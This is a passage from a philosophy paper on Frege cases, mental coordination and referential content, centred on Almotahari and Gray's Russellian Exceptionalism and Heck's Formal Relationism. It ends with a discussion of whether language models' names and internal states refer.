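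Kripke's own example of Peter is a problem for this proposal. Peter hears about Paderewski the musician and, in another conversation, about Paderewski the statesman, and wrongly thinks they are two men. Both of his uses of the name go back to the same naming, but his thoughts about the musician and the statesman are not coordinated. The example also shows that a shared surface form does not guarantee coordination in a person's thoughts.

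A Fregean could say the senses differ because Peter picked up the name on two occasions. But in James Pryor's version of the case, Peter learns everything in one conversation and later, because his memory fails, comes to think he had heard about two men. Relationists expect the same difficulty for any account of sense, because a thinker could always fail to notice that two of her thoughts meet the account's test for having the same sense. Gray notes that this objection assumes sameness of sense is always obvious to the thinker, which John Campbell, himself a Fregean, has denied. If Campbell is right, the objection fails. But then someone could want y to be happy and believe y to be unhappy through the same sense without realising it, and (F) would seem to face a new version of Case 2.

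Fine also argues that thoughts can lack coordination without any difference in sense. He imagines someone at the centre of a perfectly symmetrical world who sees identical twins, one on each side, and names them both "Bruce". Her thoughts about the two Bruces aren't coordinated, and her descriptions don't distinguish them. Sosa replied that she still sees them from different perspectives, which could affect how she acts. To avoid this reply, Pryor imagined a creature whose eyes are on separate stalks and do not combine into one field of view. It has two matching experiences of a single sphere without any sense of where one is in relation to the other. Gray, in *Indistinguishable Senses*, doubts this line of argument, and in *Minimal Fregeanism* he relies on Peter's more ordinary mistake instead.

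Relationists need to explain why coordination is part of content. According to *Debates on Semantic Relationism* (2025), their basic idea is that coordination should be part of a sentence's content because it is a semantic relation. But a coordination scheme doesn't affect whether any proposition is true. Nathan Salmon, a Russellian, argues in *Against Semantic Relationism* that Fine's notion is either redundant or empty, and that coordination, if real, is not semantic. A Relationist who accepts Explanationism can reply that coordination belongs to content if explanations of people's actions have to mention it. She and the Russellian disagree about whether such explanations have to mention it.

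### How a Fregean can answer the collapse argument

The best Fregean answer is to reject the second premise and show that the nature of a sense can explain something. For this, Gray draws on the work of Gareth Evans, Christopher Peacocke, John Campbell and Imogen Dickie, who hold that seeing a thing gives us a special way of thinking about it.

In Gray's example, you see an apple in front of you, think that it is tasty and reach for it. Now suppose your eyes are closed, and a friend tells you that his favourite apple, which he calls Crunchy, is tasty. You do not reach out, even though Crunchy is the apple in front of you. A Relationist would say that your "Crunchy" belief is not coordinated with the right other beliefs, such as beliefs about where the apple is. The Fregean answers that those beliefs would not be enough to guide your hand as sight does. On this view, thinking of an apple by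 seeing it partly consists in being able to track it and act on it, and no collection of beliefs about the apple amounts to that ability.

If this is right, some senses explain action in a way that coordination cannot. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove senses from psychology altogether, but Almotahari and Gray's argument is only about Relational Fregeanism, and a Fregean who gives this reply has become a Substantive Fregean. She still has to explain Case 2, where Frederica hears about her neighbour under an unfamiliar name. The apple example gives no reason to think that Frederica's two names need different senses as well as a lack of coordination.

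A Fregean could guarantee that uncoordinated representations have different senses by defining the sense of a representation as the class of all representations coordinated with it. Gray thinks this is coherent but pointless, since such senses would explain nothing that coordination doesn't already explain.

It also fits badly with another purpose Frege had for senses. As Cumming explains in *From Coordination to Content* (2013), Frege's picture requires a content that is finer than reference but that different people can share. Suppose Peter has a friend, Masha, who knows that there is only one Paderewski. They agree that Paderewski is musical and that he is a statesman. If agreement requires coordination between their beliefs, then each of Peter's two beliefs is coordinated with one of Masha's. Masha's two beliefs are also coordinated with each other, but Peter's are not. We therefore cannot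 sort the four beliefs into separate classes without either losing one of the agreements or putting Peter's two beliefs in the same class.

Gray's own view, Minimal Fregeanism, includes both senses and coordination, but neither determines the other. "I" thoughts and thoughts about things we see can have distinctive senses, while Peter's two ways of thinking of Paderewski can share a sense without being coordinated. Fregeans who accept this view can no longer use their usual test for a difference in sense, which is whether someone could rationally accept one thought and doubt the other. Peter can rationally believe that Paderewski is a musician in one set of thoughts and doubt it in the other, but on Gray's view this shows only that the thoughts are not coordinated.

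## Mixed-level explanations: content together with implementation

Almotahari and Gray think that "other things being equal, albino ravens are white" is a true and explanatory generalisation, as "ravens are black" is, even though albino ravens are not a species. They use the example to show how facts about implementation could help explain what Frederica does without being part of the content of her attitudes.

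### Why albino ravens are not a species

Some true generalisations do not explain their instances. For example, pennies conduct electricity, but they do so because they are metal. The generalisation about pennies is more specific than the explanation needs to be. Almotahari and Gray point out that a Russellian can say much the same about (F), the Fregean generalisation about someone who thinks of a person through the same sense twice. She can accept that something like (F) is true and still think it too detailed to explain why people cheer one another up.

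"Albino ravens are white" explains something. Various genes can make a raven albino, so replacing the statement with one about genes would give a long list of alternatives. The list would also obscure the fact that albino ravens resemble other ravens in everything but colour. Even their colour comes about in much the same way as other ravens' colour does, through their genes.

Natural selection did not produce the whiteness of albino ravens in the way that it produced the blackness of other ravens. For this reason, Almotahari and Gray call "ravens are black" a canonical generalisation and "albino ravens are white" a mixed-level one. A mixed-level generalisation is about what happens when members of a kind have an abnormal make-up at a lower level. Here, the kind is a species and the abnormality is genetic.

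Almotahari and Gray apply the same distinction to attitudes and call the result Inegalitarianism, the claim that only some explanatory generalisations about attitudes, the canonical ones, settle what belongs to content. They take the canonical generalisations to be the rationalising ones. This is an important amendment to Explanationism because, if every good explanation settled what belongs to content, a single good explanation that had to mention coordination would refute Russellianism, and Case 3 seems to require such an explanation.

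### The objection from Case 3

In Case 3, Frederica does nothing when she hears about "Lady Gaga" on the radio, but she tries to cheer "Stefani" up after going next door. She has met both conditions in (R) since the broadcast, so it is hard to see how meeting them could explain why she acts only after the visit.

The objection comes from Heck's *Solving Frege's Puzzle* (2012), which uses a change of mood as its example. Another Fred does not know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is Mark Twain. He admires Twain's books but is not much affected when he reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and he is very upset because he was very fond of Clemens.

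If Fred had not read the newspaper, we would say that he was upset because he had just come to believe that Clemens had died. Heck finds it incredible that reading about Twain should rule out this explanation. But if believing is only a relation between a person and a referential content, his reading does rule it out, because Fred already had the belief when the grocer spoke to him.

Someone who holds this simple view could look for a different belief that Fred acquired from the grocer. Heck considers three suggestions, two of them adapted from what David Braun and Scott Soames have said about belief reports:

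- Fred came to believe that his eccentric neighbour had died.
- He came to believe that the person named "Sam Clemens" had died.
- He came to believe a single conjunction, that Clemens was his neighbour and had died.

But if we describe Fred's beliefs by reference alone, he could have inferred any of these as soon as he read the newspaper. He already believed that a certain man was his neighbour and was named "Sam Clemens", and he now believed that this same man had died. So we still have to explain why he did not draw the inference until he spoke to the grocer, which was the original puzzle.

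This is a strong argument against the simple view, but Almotahari and Gray do not hold that view, since they allow for guises as well as contents. So they can agree with Heck that Fred gets a new belief from the grocer, as long as it has the same content as the one he got from the newspaper. But they still have to say how a new belief with an old content can explain anything.

### Why she acted, and why she acted then

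Almotahari and Gray answer by separating two questions about Frederica. If we ask why she tried to cheer Stefani up, (R) gives the answer, and it is the same answer as in Case 1. She wanted Stefani to be happy and believed that she was unhappy. If we ask why she tried after the visit and not after the broadcast, we need a mixed-level generalisation. Theirs, in slightly simpler words, is:

> (R+) Other things being equal, if someone wants y to be happy and believes y to be unhappy, but these attitudes are not coordinated, she will do nothing; if she later acquires a belief that y is unhappy which is coordinated with the desire, she will then try to cheer y up.

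Two claims in (R+) are about implementation, namely that the first belief is not coordinated with the desire and that the later belief is. The rest is about people, times, kinds of attitude and what those attitudes represent. We cannot leave out the claims about coordination, because the first half of (R+) would then imply that someone who meets the conditions in (R) does nothing, which contradicts (R).

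On this account, Frederica met the conditions in (R) abnormally after the broadcast and normally after the visit. (R+) also explains why she did nothing at first, by citing her lack of coordination. Because that lack did not give her a reason to do nothing, (R+) is not a purely rationalising explanation.

Almotahari and Gray say that (R+) does not compete with (R) and that its explanatory power is "parasitic" on (R). An explanation of why albino ravens are white draws on how ravens in general get their colour. Similarly, (R+) draws on the fact that wanting someone to be happy and believing she is unhappy together give a person a reason to cheer her up.

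A Relationist could argue that the dependence runs the other way. The second half of (R+) is very close to her generalisation (C), and it seems to explain Frederica's behaviour in Case 1 as well as in Case 3. Almotahari and Gray accept (R+), so they cannot reply that the second half is false. They have to show that coordination is a background condition that the canonical generalisation can leave unstated.

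The division into two questions also has a drawback. Suppose that in Case 1 Frederica found out at noon that Stefani was unhappy and phoned straight away. We would explain why she did not phone at ten by saying she did not believe it yet. Now suppose she had also heard about "Lady Gaga" on the radio at nine. According to Almotahari and Gray, we then need a mixed-level explanation of why she did not phone at ten, even though the broadcast seemed to her to have nothing to do with her neighbour. This is part of what Heck found so hard to believe about Fred and the newspaper. Almotahari and Gray can at least explain why she did not phone, but their explanation is of a different kind from the one we would give if she had not heard the broadcast.

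### Formal Relationism

Heck gives the same kind of explanation whether or not Fred has read the newspaper. Like a Russellian, Heck holds that the belief from the newspaper and the belief from the grocer have the same content. They differ in how they relate to Fred's other beliefs. Only the belief from the grocer is "formally related" to his belief that Clemens is his neighbour, so only that belief lets him infer that his neighbour has died. Almotahari, a critic, named this view Formal Relationism in *Flaws of Formal Relationism*.

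Like coordination, formal relatedness makes a separate premise about identity unnecessary. Heck argues that there must be such a relation. Suppose Fred reasons that Clemens has died, that Clemens is his neighbour, and therefore that his neighbour has died. If he needed the premise that Clemens is Clemens, he would also need a premise to connect the Clemens in that premise with the Clemens in the others, and so on without end. So in some inferences, the thinker must take it for granted that the premises are about the same thing.

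Heck is inclined to explain formal relatedness between beliefs by shared words in a language of thought, but thinks that psychological laws should not mention those words. We have no reason to suppose that different people use the same mental words, so a law about a particular word would probably apply to only one person. A law that requires only that two beliefs be formally related can apply to anyone, however their minds implement that relation.

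For this reason Heck says that implementation is "neither here nor there" in psychological explanation. Heck uses "implementation" narrowly, for things like mental words and neurons. Formal relatedness is still an implementation fact in the broader sense, though a fairly abstract one, because it is not part of what the beliefs represent.

Almotahari and Gray acknowledge that their view resembles Formal Relationism. On both views, content is purely referential and coordination is not part of it. But Heck denies that there are laws like (R). In Fred's case, such a law would be that someone who believes of a man both that he has died and that he is her neighbour can, other things being equal, infer that her neighbour has died. Heck thinks that Frege cases show that this law is false, and that the true law also requires the two beliefs to be formally related.

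If we treat (R) in the same way, we have to mention coordination even to explain Frederica's phone call in Case 1. So on Heck's view, we regularly need facts beyond content to explain what people do, while on Almotahari and Gray's, we need them only for special questions, such as why Frederica did not act sooner.

Heck also doubts that Frege cases are special. Heck once saw a cat outside that looked very much like Joe, Heck's indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe, who had escaped. Recognising something means discovering that a thing we perceive is one we already know about, and people do this all the time. Heck raises this point against Fodor, whose view seemed to leave such discoveries without any psychological explanation.

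This is less of a problem for Almotahari and Gray, who can give a mixed-level explanation of how someone comes to recognise her cat. They also do not use "abnormal" to mean "rare". But if we need mixed-level explanations for something as ordinary as recognising a cat, such explanations make up a large part of psychology, and comparing them to albino ravens makes them sound more marginal than they are.

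### Whether content still explains anything

If psychological explanations always cite formal relations, content may have nothing left to explain. Almotahari presses this worry by imagining a theorist who thinks beliefs have only two possible contents, truth and falsity. She could copy Heck's explanation of Fred's inference, citing the same formal relations between his mental representations but substituting a truth value wherever Heck mentions Clemens, death or being a neighbour. The contents would explain nothing in her version, and it is not clear why they should explain anything in Heck's.

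Heck's *In Defense of Formal Relationism* replies that we have to explain why Fred's new belief has the content it does. If Clemens was not in fact Fred's neighbour, we can know whether Clemens has died without knowing whether Fred's neighbour has. So the imagined theorist cannot predict whether the content of Fred's new belief is truth or falsity. But if we know which things and properties his premises are about, and how the beliefs are formally related, we can work out exactly what he will conclude.

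This seems right, and we can say something similar about action. We could not tell from formal relations alone that Frederica will try to cheer someone up, or whom.

Almotahari also argues that Heck relies on two conflicting claims. The first is that an inference is intelligible only if the beliefs in it are formally related in the right way. For example, it is a fallacy to reason that if Clemens has died then Martha is upset, that Martha is upset, and therefore that Clemens has died. We can understand that mistake, but the reasoning would be incoherent if the first premise said "Twain" instead of "Clemens". The second claim is that formally related beliefs share something in what they represent. Fred's beliefs are alike in being about Twain, which is part of Heck's argument for including things like Twain in content.

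Almotahari illustrates the conflict with a logician, Kurt, who is watching an object and judges that it has a certain property. While he blinks, a duplicate replaces the object. Kurt then judges that "it" has a second property and infers that something has both. We can easily understand his mistake, so his two judgements should be formally related, but they are about different objects.

Heck's reply mostly concerns beliefs that are about nothing, such as the belief that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. This does not help with Kurt, who is thinking about two real objects. But Heck adds that the argument about content needs to hold only for typical beliefs, which answers the objection because Kurt's situation is far from typical. Heck therefore cannot object to exceptions in general when Almotahari and Gray defend (R), and has to argue that Frege cases in particular are not exceptions.

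At the time, Almotahari concluded that putting coordination into content, as Fine does, was more promising. The later paper with Gray leaves coordination out. Russellian Exceptionalism is less exposed to the worry that content explains nothing, because (R) cites only what people's attitudes represent.

### What ordinary belief reports convey

If someone asked why Frederica did not try to cheer Stefani up until after her visit, we would probably say that she had only just found out that Stefani was unhappy. This explanation sounds good and does not mention coordination, but it is false if "found out that Stefani was unhappy" specifies only a referential content, because Frederica had believed that content since the broadcast.

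Heck raises this as a difficulty for Russellians who say that believing involves a guise but that belief reports leave guises out. On their view, ordinary speakers cannot report the change in Fred that explains his mood. Even philosophers do not know how to refer to Fred's particular ways of thinking of Clemens. A Russellian could say that "Fred came to believe that Clemens had died" communicates the change although it is literally false, but then "Fred was upset because he came to believe that Clemens had died" should also be false, since what follows "because" is false.

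Hybrid accounts of belief reports avoid this difficulty. Almotahari and Gray mention versions by Mark Crimmins and John Perry, by Mark Richard, and by Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman. On these accounts, the truth of a report depends partly on the content of its "that"-clause and partly on what the context requires of the state with that content. For example, if we say Frederica has found out that Stefani is unhappy, the context might require a belief that Frederica connects with the woman next door. The belief she got from her visit meets this requirement, but the one she got from the radio does not.

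If a hybrid account is correct, ordinary speakers give mixed-level explanations all the time without special vocabulary. Almotahari and Gray welcome this, because the "that"-clause then supplies the content part of the explanation and the context supplies the implementation part. Heck leans the same way, and thinks that a report such as "Fred believes that Clemens has died and also believes that Clemens is his neighbour" is sometimes true only if the two beliefs are formally related. Heck does not have a theory of how the words come to require this.

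Hybrid accounts let Russellians about attitudes agree that it is false to say that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly. They also make it harder to use Explanationism's method of reading the content of attitudes off everyday explanations. If "she found out that Stefani was unhappy" combines content with implementation, we can't tell from its wording which part is which, so Almotahari and Gray need some other way to tell them apart.

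## The argument that reference suffices for rationalising explanation

Almotahari and Gray separate content from implementation by asking what gave a person her reason to act. They argue that we can always answer this by mentioning only what her attitudes refer to. The argument also gives Exceptionalism something it has lacked so far, which is a reason, independent of Russellianism, to treat Case 2 as an exception. It has five premises:

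1. Content includes whatever the canonical generalisations about attitudes have to mention, and nothing else.
2. The canonical generalisations are the rationalising ones.
3. Sometimes attitudes give a person a reason to act partly because they are about the same thing. She normally has such attitudes as a result of inquiry into that thing.
4. Inquiry into a thing normally produces coordinated attitudes about it.
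5. No rationalising generalisation requires accidental coreference, which is reference to the same thing by attitudes that are not coordinated.

The two premises about inquiry imply that attitudes like these are normally coordinated. A generalisation that holds other things being equal can then leave coordination unstated, much as "ravens are black" leaves out genes. The premise about accidental coreference rules out another use for coordination, namely describing people who act as they do because they lack it. Almotahari and Gray conclude that rationalising generalisations need to mention only referential content, and therefore that attitudes have no other content. They aim the argument at Relationists but think it works equally well against Relational Fregeans if we replace coordination with sameness of sense.

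### Why rationalising generalisations settle content

Philosophers who otherwise disagree commonly accept the second premise. Almotahari and Gray quote Frank Ramsey, Daniel Dennett and seven others who connect attitudes with actions that have a good chance of satisfying the agent's desires. Two of the nine, John Campbell and J. R. G. Williams, are Fregeans, so one can accept the premise without accepting Russellianism.

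Almotahari and Gray support it by comparing (R) with a less kind generalisation: other things being equal, someone who wants y to resent her and believes y to be unhappy will mock y's unhappiness. The same belief leads to comfort or mockery, depending on the desire. Suppose instead that believing someone to be unhappy led to useful behaviour in people who wanted to help her, but to random behaviour in everyone else. Almotahari and Gray think that the patterns would then not last. On their view, the patterns arise and persist because they help people get what they want, just as natural selection produces and sustains the traits of ravens.

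An action can fail and still have a rationalising explanation, as when Frederica phones but Stefani has been happy all along. Almotahari and Gray require only that if Frederica's belief is true and she gets what she wants, this is no accident. They also understand success broadly, so an inference succeeds when it leads to a true belief.

Wakefield's objection to Fodor, that psychology has to explain inaction as well as action, applies to this premise, since reference alone can't explain why Frederica stays at home in Case 2.

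Almotahari and Gray doubt his assumption that whatever follows from a law of psychology is also a law of psychology, and they support this doubt with an example about pennies. If metal conducts electricity, then metal pennies conduct electricity, but nobody would call the statement about pennies a law of materials science. So even if the laws of psychology imply that Frederica will stay at home, it does not follow that explanations of why people stay at home help to settle what content is.

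This answers Wakefield's argument, but his conclusion could still be true. "She didn't phone because she had no idea that her neighbour was unhappy" sounds like good psychology, whatever we think about laws. If Frederica leaves Stefani alone because she thinks Stefani wants privacy, she has a reason to leave her alone, and a rationalising generalisation can cover what she does. In Case 2, however, she has no reason not to phone and just sees no reason to do it. We explain this by saying what she lacks, and the lack matters only because she would have phoned without it. So the explanation of her inaction depends on a generalisation about when people act, which is what the second premise requires.

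A Relationist can accept all of this and say that Frederica lacks a coordinated belief. The fact that people's actions usually succeed does not support the Russellian either, since, as Aydede and Robbins point out, a psychology with finer contents depends on it just as much. If rationalising generalisations do favour reference, the premises about inquiry and accidental coreference must be the reason.

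### Mental files and inquiry

Most pairs of attitudes don't give anyone a reason to act. Almotahari and Gray imagine that Frederica wants Stefani to become President and believes that Stefani likes tulips. Nothing in particular follows about what Frederica should do. It takes some work to acquire a belief and a desire that together point to an action with a good chance of success, and people who have such a pair usually didn't get it by luck.

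Almotahari and Gray describe this work in terms of mental files, the bundles in which people keep what they know about someone. They use "file" only as shorthand for a body of coordinated attitudes together with abilities such as recognising the person. Frederica's "Stefani"-file includes her neighbour's address and usual manner, and is connected to her ability to recognise her by sight or by her voice on the phone. Her "Gaga"-file is connected to other abilities, such as recognising the singer in an elaborate costume.

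Inquiry, in their loose sense, is using the contents of a file on something to get into a position to achieve an aim concerning that thing. In Case 1, we can suppose that Frederica cares how Stefani is, so she drops by for a chat. Knowing where Stefani lives and how Stefani usually talks helps Frederica notice that something is wrong. Her interest in Stefani leads her to look, and the belief she gains goes into the same file as that interest.

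In Case 2 she may care about Stefani just as much, but she learns of the singer's unhappiness from a radio report. Nothing in her "Stefani"-file helped her acquire this belief. She now believes that a certain woman is unhappy and wants that woman to be happy, but it is a coincidence that these attitudes are about the same woman.

Almotahari and Gray say that Frederica acquires her attitudes normally in Case 1 and abnormally in Case 2. By "normal" they mean what results from proper functioning, rather than what happens most often. Growing into an oak is normal for an acorn in this sense, even though most acorns never do. The difference between the cases would remain even if people very often had two unconnected files on the same person, because a file tends to develop beliefs and desires that work together, while no mechanism puts a desire into one file and a matching belief into another.

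One can object that nothing malfunctions in Case 2, since the radio works, Frederica understands the report, and she stores what she learns in the right file. But a combination can be accidental even when each part came about properly. Two old friends who take different trains may meet by chance at a station, even if both trains ran perfectly. Likewise, Frederica's desire and belief can each result from proper functioning while the pair does not. This answers the objection, although Frederica still has nothing like the albino raven's genetic defect.

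A harder problem is how loosely to read "inquiry". Suppose Frederica is not trying to find anything out, but overhears the postman say that Stefani Germanotta is unhappy. She phones, and (R) explains why she does. This case is normal by premise 3 only if overhearing counts as inquiry. Almotahari and Gray can allow this, since they say that being sensitive to evidence about Stefani's state of mind may be enough. But the more we count as inquiry, the closer premise 3 comes to the bare claim that people normally acquire such attitudes in a coordinated way. That claim was supposed to follow from the two premises about inquiry.

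They can reply that inquiry is a process we can identify without looking at its result. When Frederica overhears the postman, she uses her "Stefani"-file to recognise the name. She might have failed to recognise it, and then the same process would have left her with an uncoordinated belief. So the premises are not true by definition, but the process they describe is simpler than the word "inquiry" suggests.

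The claim that inquiry normally yields coordinated attitudes is easier to defend. Frederica would have little reason to go next door to find out how Stefani was if what she learned there usually ended up unconnected to her interest in Stefani. Almotahari and Gray add that Fregeans cannot consistently deny this claim. Gareth Evans, Campbell and François Recanati all connect the sense of a thought with the thinker's ways of tracking a thing, so they too expect that what someone learns through inquiry will normally be coordinated with what she already thinks.

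The hardest cases for this premise are inquiries into who somebody is. Suppose a detective wants to arrest a burglar, whoever he is, and has learned that the butler is leaving on the five o'clock train. The butler is the burglar, but she doesn't know that. Her investigation is going well, even though her desire and belief are uncoordinated and about the same man. When she works out that the butler is the burglar, she goes to the station, and she may be relying on a separate judgement of identity.

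Almotahari and Gray set aside cases where an explicit judgement of identity links two files. But the detective relies on such a judgement with a mind that is working properly, so coordination cannot be the only normal way to have attitudes that together give someone a reason to act. A Russellian could treat a judgement of identity as another normal way to connect those attitudes. This would add nothing to content, but it would complicate the account of what is normal.

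### Accidental coreference and generalisation (M)

A Relationist can also describe people whose attitudes are about the same thing but are not coordinated. If some rationalising generalisation held only for such people, we could not state it in terms of reference alone. The generalisation would have to describe an act that someone has a reason to perform only because two of her attitudes are about the same thing and she does not realise it. Almotahari and Gray think there are obviously no such acts.

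This does not mean that uncoordinated attitudes cannot give someone a reason to act. Suppose that in Case 2 Frederica also believes that "Stefani" is mean-spirited and enjoys hearing about miserable celebrities. She then has a reason to phone Stefani and tell her that Lady Gaga is unhappy. Almotahari and Gray explain this with another generalisation, which in slightly simpler words is:

> (M) Other things being equal, anyone who wants y to be happy, believes y to be mean-spirited and believes z to be unhappy will tell y about z's unhappiness.

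In Case 2, y and z are the same woman, but (M) doesn't require them to be. If Frederica had believed instead that Miley Cyrus was unhappy, she would have told Stefani about that, for the same reason. So the coreference is irrelevant to why she phones.

(M) has a problem, because it also applies when y and z are the same person and Frederica knows it. Suppose she wants Stefani to be happy and believes, under that name, that Stefani is both mean-spirited and unhappy. (M) then implies that, other things being equal, she will ring Stefani to tell her about her own unhappiness, which is absurd. We can't fix (M) by requiring y and z to be different people, because it would then no longer cover Case 2. It seems we have to require that Frederica's thoughts about y and z are not coordinated, but a Relationist could then say that lack of coordination belongs in rationalising generalisations after all.

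But we can repair (M) without mentioning coordination. Frederica phones because she thinks the news will please Stefani. If we add the condition that she believes y would enjoy hearing about z's unhappiness, (M) still covers Case 2, because she thinks that "Stefani" would enjoy hearing about "Gaga". It no longer covers the absurd case, because she doesn't think that Stefani would enjoy hearing about her own unhappiness. So we can keep the premise if we state the generalisation more fully.

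### Whether (R) hides a condition that (C) states

(C) adds to (R) the condition that the desire and the belief be coordinated. Almotahari and Gray regard them as two descriptions of one pattern. On their view, (C) makes explicit something that should stay in the background, so it does not really compete with (R). A Relationist can reply that (R) relies on the condition without stating it. If Frederica would not have phoned without coordination, it is hard to see why an explanation of her phoning should leave it out.

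A test that Almotahari and Gray used against Fregeans in their earlier paper strengthens this reply. They took it from Stephen Yablo, who holds that an explanation should include no more detail than the effect depends on. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck when a light is red but not when it is green. One day the light is scarlet, and she pecks. She would have pecked if the light had been another shade of red, so she pecked because it was red, not because it was scarlet.

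In Almotahari and Gray's example, Fred writes Clemens a flattering letter. They ask whether Fred would still have flattered him if his desire and belief had referred to the same things but had not both involved his "Clemens"-sense. They expect he would, because a change in the sense of one attitude would normally come with the same change in the other. They compare this to two pennies that a mint strikes one second apart. If one had a different design, the other almost certainly would too, because the mint would hardly have changed designs in that second. So we can leave the particular sense out of the explanation, as we can the shade of red.

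But the test gives the opposite result for coordination. If Frederica had had the same desire and belief without coordination, she would not have phoned, so coordination is like the light's being red. The earlier argument therefore does not help a Russellian against (C), which may be why the later paper relies on inquiry.

A Russellian can answer that the test would also count against "ravens are black", since a raven without the usual genes for pigment would not have been black. If Almotahari and Gray are right to leave genes out of the generalisation about ravens, they can defend leaving out coordination in a similar way.

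The comparison isn't perfect. Mentioning genes makes the traits of ravens look unrelated because the genes differ from trait to trait, whereas coordination is the same condition wherever a generalisation needs two attitudes to be about one thing. Adding it would make the generalisations longer but wouldn't make them look unrelated. However, because the condition never changes, we could state it once, as the principle of Exceptionalism does, and leave it out of the particular generalisations.

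The premises about inquiry show that a Russellian is entitled to leave coordination unstated. This answers the charge of special pleading, because the premises concern how people acquire attitudes and do not assume that content is referential. It is less clear that she ought to leave coordination unstated. Almotahari and Gray say that the austerity of her vocabulary counts in its favour, which seems right if a generalisation need not mention background conditions. A Relationist will deny that, and I don't think the argument gives her much reason to change her mind.

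### Whether content should be coarser still

If austerity is a virtue, referential content may not be austere enough. Some philosophers identify the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The belief that Stefani is unhappy is true in exactly the same worlds as the belief that Stefani is unhappy and seven is prime, since seven is prime in every world. So the two beliefs have the same possible-worlds content, but they differ in referential content because only the second is about seven.

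A supporter of possible-worlds content could say that Russellians make the same mistake they accuse Fregeans of making. On her view, the fact that a belief involves a particular number is part of how a mind implements it. Coarse contents can also be useful. Williamson points out in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles* that formal models of knowledge and probability tend to leave out differences that matter to thinkers, for the sake of mathematical simplicity and power.

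Almotahari and Gray would not oppose an argument for coarser content in principle, but they doubt that a defender of possible-worlds content could use much of their argument. Their claims about what is normal concern attitudes about the same thing, and they do not see how to state those claims in terms of possible worlds. They note that Heck prefers Russellian content for much the same reason.

This reply is incomplete because a supporter of possible worlds can agree that parts of Frederica's mental states refer to her neighbour and say that this is another implementation fact. The supporter could then accept the premises about inquiry as claims about implementation.

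A better reply is that she would need a further claim about what is normal, and that claim is implausible. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they all have the same possible-worlds content. As far as content goes, then, someone who believes that seven is prime would believe every theorem. To treat people who have not worked out the theorems as exceptions, she would have to say that a properly functioning mind normally acquires all these beliefs together. But a mathematician can spend ten years looking for a proof without malfunctioning. Almotahari and Gray also count inferences among the things people do for reasons, and possible-worlds content cannot distinguish the premises of a mathematical proof from its conclusion.

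I think this is enough to stop the argument for austerity from leading all the way to possible worlds. It doesn't show that referential content has exactly the right coarseness, and Almotahari and Gray's earlier paper left open how a possible-worlds version of their generalisations would do on Yablo's test.

### Which premises depend on human minds

The first premise is about how to construct a theory of content, and the premise about accidental coreference is about what can be a reason for what. Neither depends on how anyone comes to have attitudes. The claim that canonical generalisations are rationalising does depend on the fact that patterns of action persist because they tend to succeed, but this could be true of many kinds of creature.

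Premises 3 and 4 depend on more specific details about Frederica. She has a lasting interest in a particular woman, can recognise her on different occasions, looks for information about her because of that interest, and stores what she finds with what she already knows. Almotahari and Gray rely on all of this when they say that Frederica's attitudes are normally coordinated.

In their earlier paper, Almotahari and Gray describe a case where coordination is a matter of luck. Fred's friend flips a coin to decide whether to tell him that "Clemens" is vain or that "Twain" is. Fred's new belief is coordinated with his desire for Clemens's good opinion if the coin lands heads, but not if it lands tails. Almotahari and Gray accept that this could happen but deny that it is normal for people like Fred.

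Suppose a creature got all its beliefs in this way and had no means of looking for more. Whether its beliefs were coordinated with its desires would always depend on the coin, and neither result would be more normal for it than the other. A Russellian could not then use premises 3 and 4 to excuse its failures to act on uncoordinated attitudes, so those failures would count against (R). Whether language models are like this creature depends on how they acquire whatever attitudes they have.

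## Whether language models have attitudes with referential content

A language model can resemble the creature whose beliefs depend on a coin only if it has beliefs, or states enough like them. It can be in a Frege case only if its names refer and it has attitudes, or something similar, that give reasons for its outputs. If the model's uses of "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" don't refer to anyone, they are not two names for one man. If it has no such attitudes, we cannot give a rationalising explanation of its outputs. Russellians, Fregeans and Relationists could assume that both conditions held because they were writing about people.

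### Whether a model's names refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to models, arguing that a word's history in a community can fix what it refers to. On this view, a model can refer to Shakespeare without having had any contact with him, but only if it belongs to our speech community, which is open to doubt. Others, including Gary Ostertag and Lisa Miracchi Titus, deny that model-generated text has any meaning.

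Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish whether a model refers to Shakespeare, as a speaker does, from whether the word "Shakespeare" refers to him when a model prints it. Suppose a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The copier has no beliefs, but the name on the copy still refers to him, because it was copied from a name that did. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

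Unlike a photocopier, models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald compare two simple programs. The first picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like a sentence formed by wind in sand. The second program replaces the names in an existing sentence with other names. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think modern models are more like the second program, because they produce intelligible text after learning from intelligible text and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

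This account has trouble with names a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

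One could say that the model's name for Robespierre gets its reference from a human's intentions, such as those of the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a random process could have produced the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They raise similar objections to relying on the intentions of the developers, the people who rate answers during training, or the reader. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, and they take this as some evidence that models have intentions.

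The evidence is only as strong as the impression that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone. A sceptic can say that it doesn't, and that readers just work out who fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge this reply, but see it as a drawback that it denies meaning to text that seems to have it. That drawback seems small for a name made up for a guessing game.

The Guetta and Norvadine examples do not depend on this dispute. People have used "Jack Back" for Guetta and, in the story, "Norvadine" for ibuprofen, so both names can refer derivatively when a model prints them, whether or not the model connects them with the more familiar names.

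However, a model without any attitudes could still print words that refer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically. Whether the sentences mean anything when she utters them is a separate question from whether she has beliefs. A model is in a Frege case only if its internal states, and not just its words, are about Guetta.

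### Whether a model's internal states are about things

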